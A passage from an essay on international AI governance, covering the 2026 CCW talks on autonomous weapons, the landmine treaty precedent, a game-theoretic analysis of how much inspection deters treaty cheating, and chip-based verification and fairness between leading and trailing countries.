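Governments also tried to use the CCW to deal with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They had discussed the subject for more than ten years when they met in Geneva in November 2026. According to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, many countries wanted binding rules or were open to negotiating them. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision.

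Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the week:

| When | What the proposal would have governments do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone there understood |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
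| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate". It argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and countries will decide after that whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

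The ambassador has a point, since two years of drafting could produce a text that another forum might adopt. But Russia and the United States kept their vetoes, and armies are already using AI to choose targets. The case is also weak evidence on whether public revulsion leads to bans, because outside Britain, people in the nine-country survey on military AI leaned slightly towards accepting a defence system that kills without human intervention. Blinding lasers seem to have been easier to ban mainly because the strongest armies could do without them.

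Løvold thinks that countries serious about controlling autonomous weapons will have to negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. After the CCW failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, which they signed the next year. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Since 2025, five European countries that border Russia have withdrawn from the treaty because they considered an invasion a greater danger than the mines.

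The *Global Call* cites the landmine treaty as evidence that smaller countries can create binding law without the great powers. They can, but a similar treaty on frontier AI would achieve much less. Dozens of countries had made or used landmines, so the treaty removed a great many of them even without the great powers. Nearly all frontier AI companies are in the United States and China, so a treaty without those two would mostly restrain countries that have no such companies.

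### How much verification is enough

The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspectors, perhaps because an army would gain so little by breaking it. A country could gain a great deal by cheating on an AI treaty, so doing without inspectors would be riskier. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

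Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to change the game. Take the prisoner's dilemma above, in which racing alone is worth 5. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of finding a secret project early enough for the other country to start racing again, which leaves both with 2. Cheating on a country that paces is then worth

5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 5 − 3*d*

This is less than the 4 from honest pacing if *d* is above 1/3, so inspectors who caught just over a third of cheats in time would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The countries would still need some trust in each other, but less as inspections improved. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a country should pace if it thought the chance of its rival pacing was above about 67%. If they caught 80%, a chance of about 22% would be enough.

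As AI research accelerates, a country that cheats needs less time to get ahead, so inspectors have less time to catch it. If they have a 10% chance each month of noticing a secret project, they have about a 52% chance of finding it within seven months, but only 27% within three. Inspections that would deter cheating today might therefore not deter it in two years.

The *Global Call* suggests an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors keep track of uranium and plutonium. Inspectors could count advanced chips in a similar way, since these are physical objects that few factories can make. Models are harder to track because anyone who has a copy can make another. The chips that train models can also run them for customers, so an inspector would need to know what a data centre was computing as well as its size. Governments would also have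 to let foreigners examine some of their companies' most valuable secrets. Anthropic was unwilling to let even METR, which is neither foreign nor a competitor, publish much of what it found.

Nuclear inspectors have made serious mistakes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on a bomb at undeclared sites. Many countries later accepted wider inspections. An AI agency might also improve after its first failure, if there were still time.

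### Who would gain from a treaty, and who could evade it

Chinese state media have called the push for a slowdown an attempt at containment, and the complaint has some merit. Suppose the leading country's AI scores 100 on some measure and its rival's scores 80. If a treaty sets a speed limit that lets each improve by 10% a year, they reach 110 and 88 after one year, and the gap grows from 20 to 22. If the treaty instead sets a ceiling of 110, the rival can catch up, so it will want the ceiling while the leader will want the speed limit. Amodei's idea of a speed limit on self-improving AI would therefore have to come with something for China, perhaps access to chips or to safety research. American officials would find that hard to offer while they are tightening chip controls.

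A treaty could entrench companies as well as countries if only the largest companies could afford to comply. Negotiators could limit this by applying the rules only to the most capable systems and exempting small developers.

The other common objection is that a company could move to a country that hadn't signed, or a government could hide a project in a military base. The *Global Call* answers that a binding treaty would give companies fewer places to go, but a few would be enough for a determined company. Control over chips is a better answer. A company that moved to a small country would still need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell.

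This works less well against China, which is trying to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the American chips they may still buy, and guessed that China's chip industry was many years behind. As long as it lags, foreign officials can estimate much of China's computing power from its imports. If Chinese factories catch up, officials will need China's permission to count its chips.
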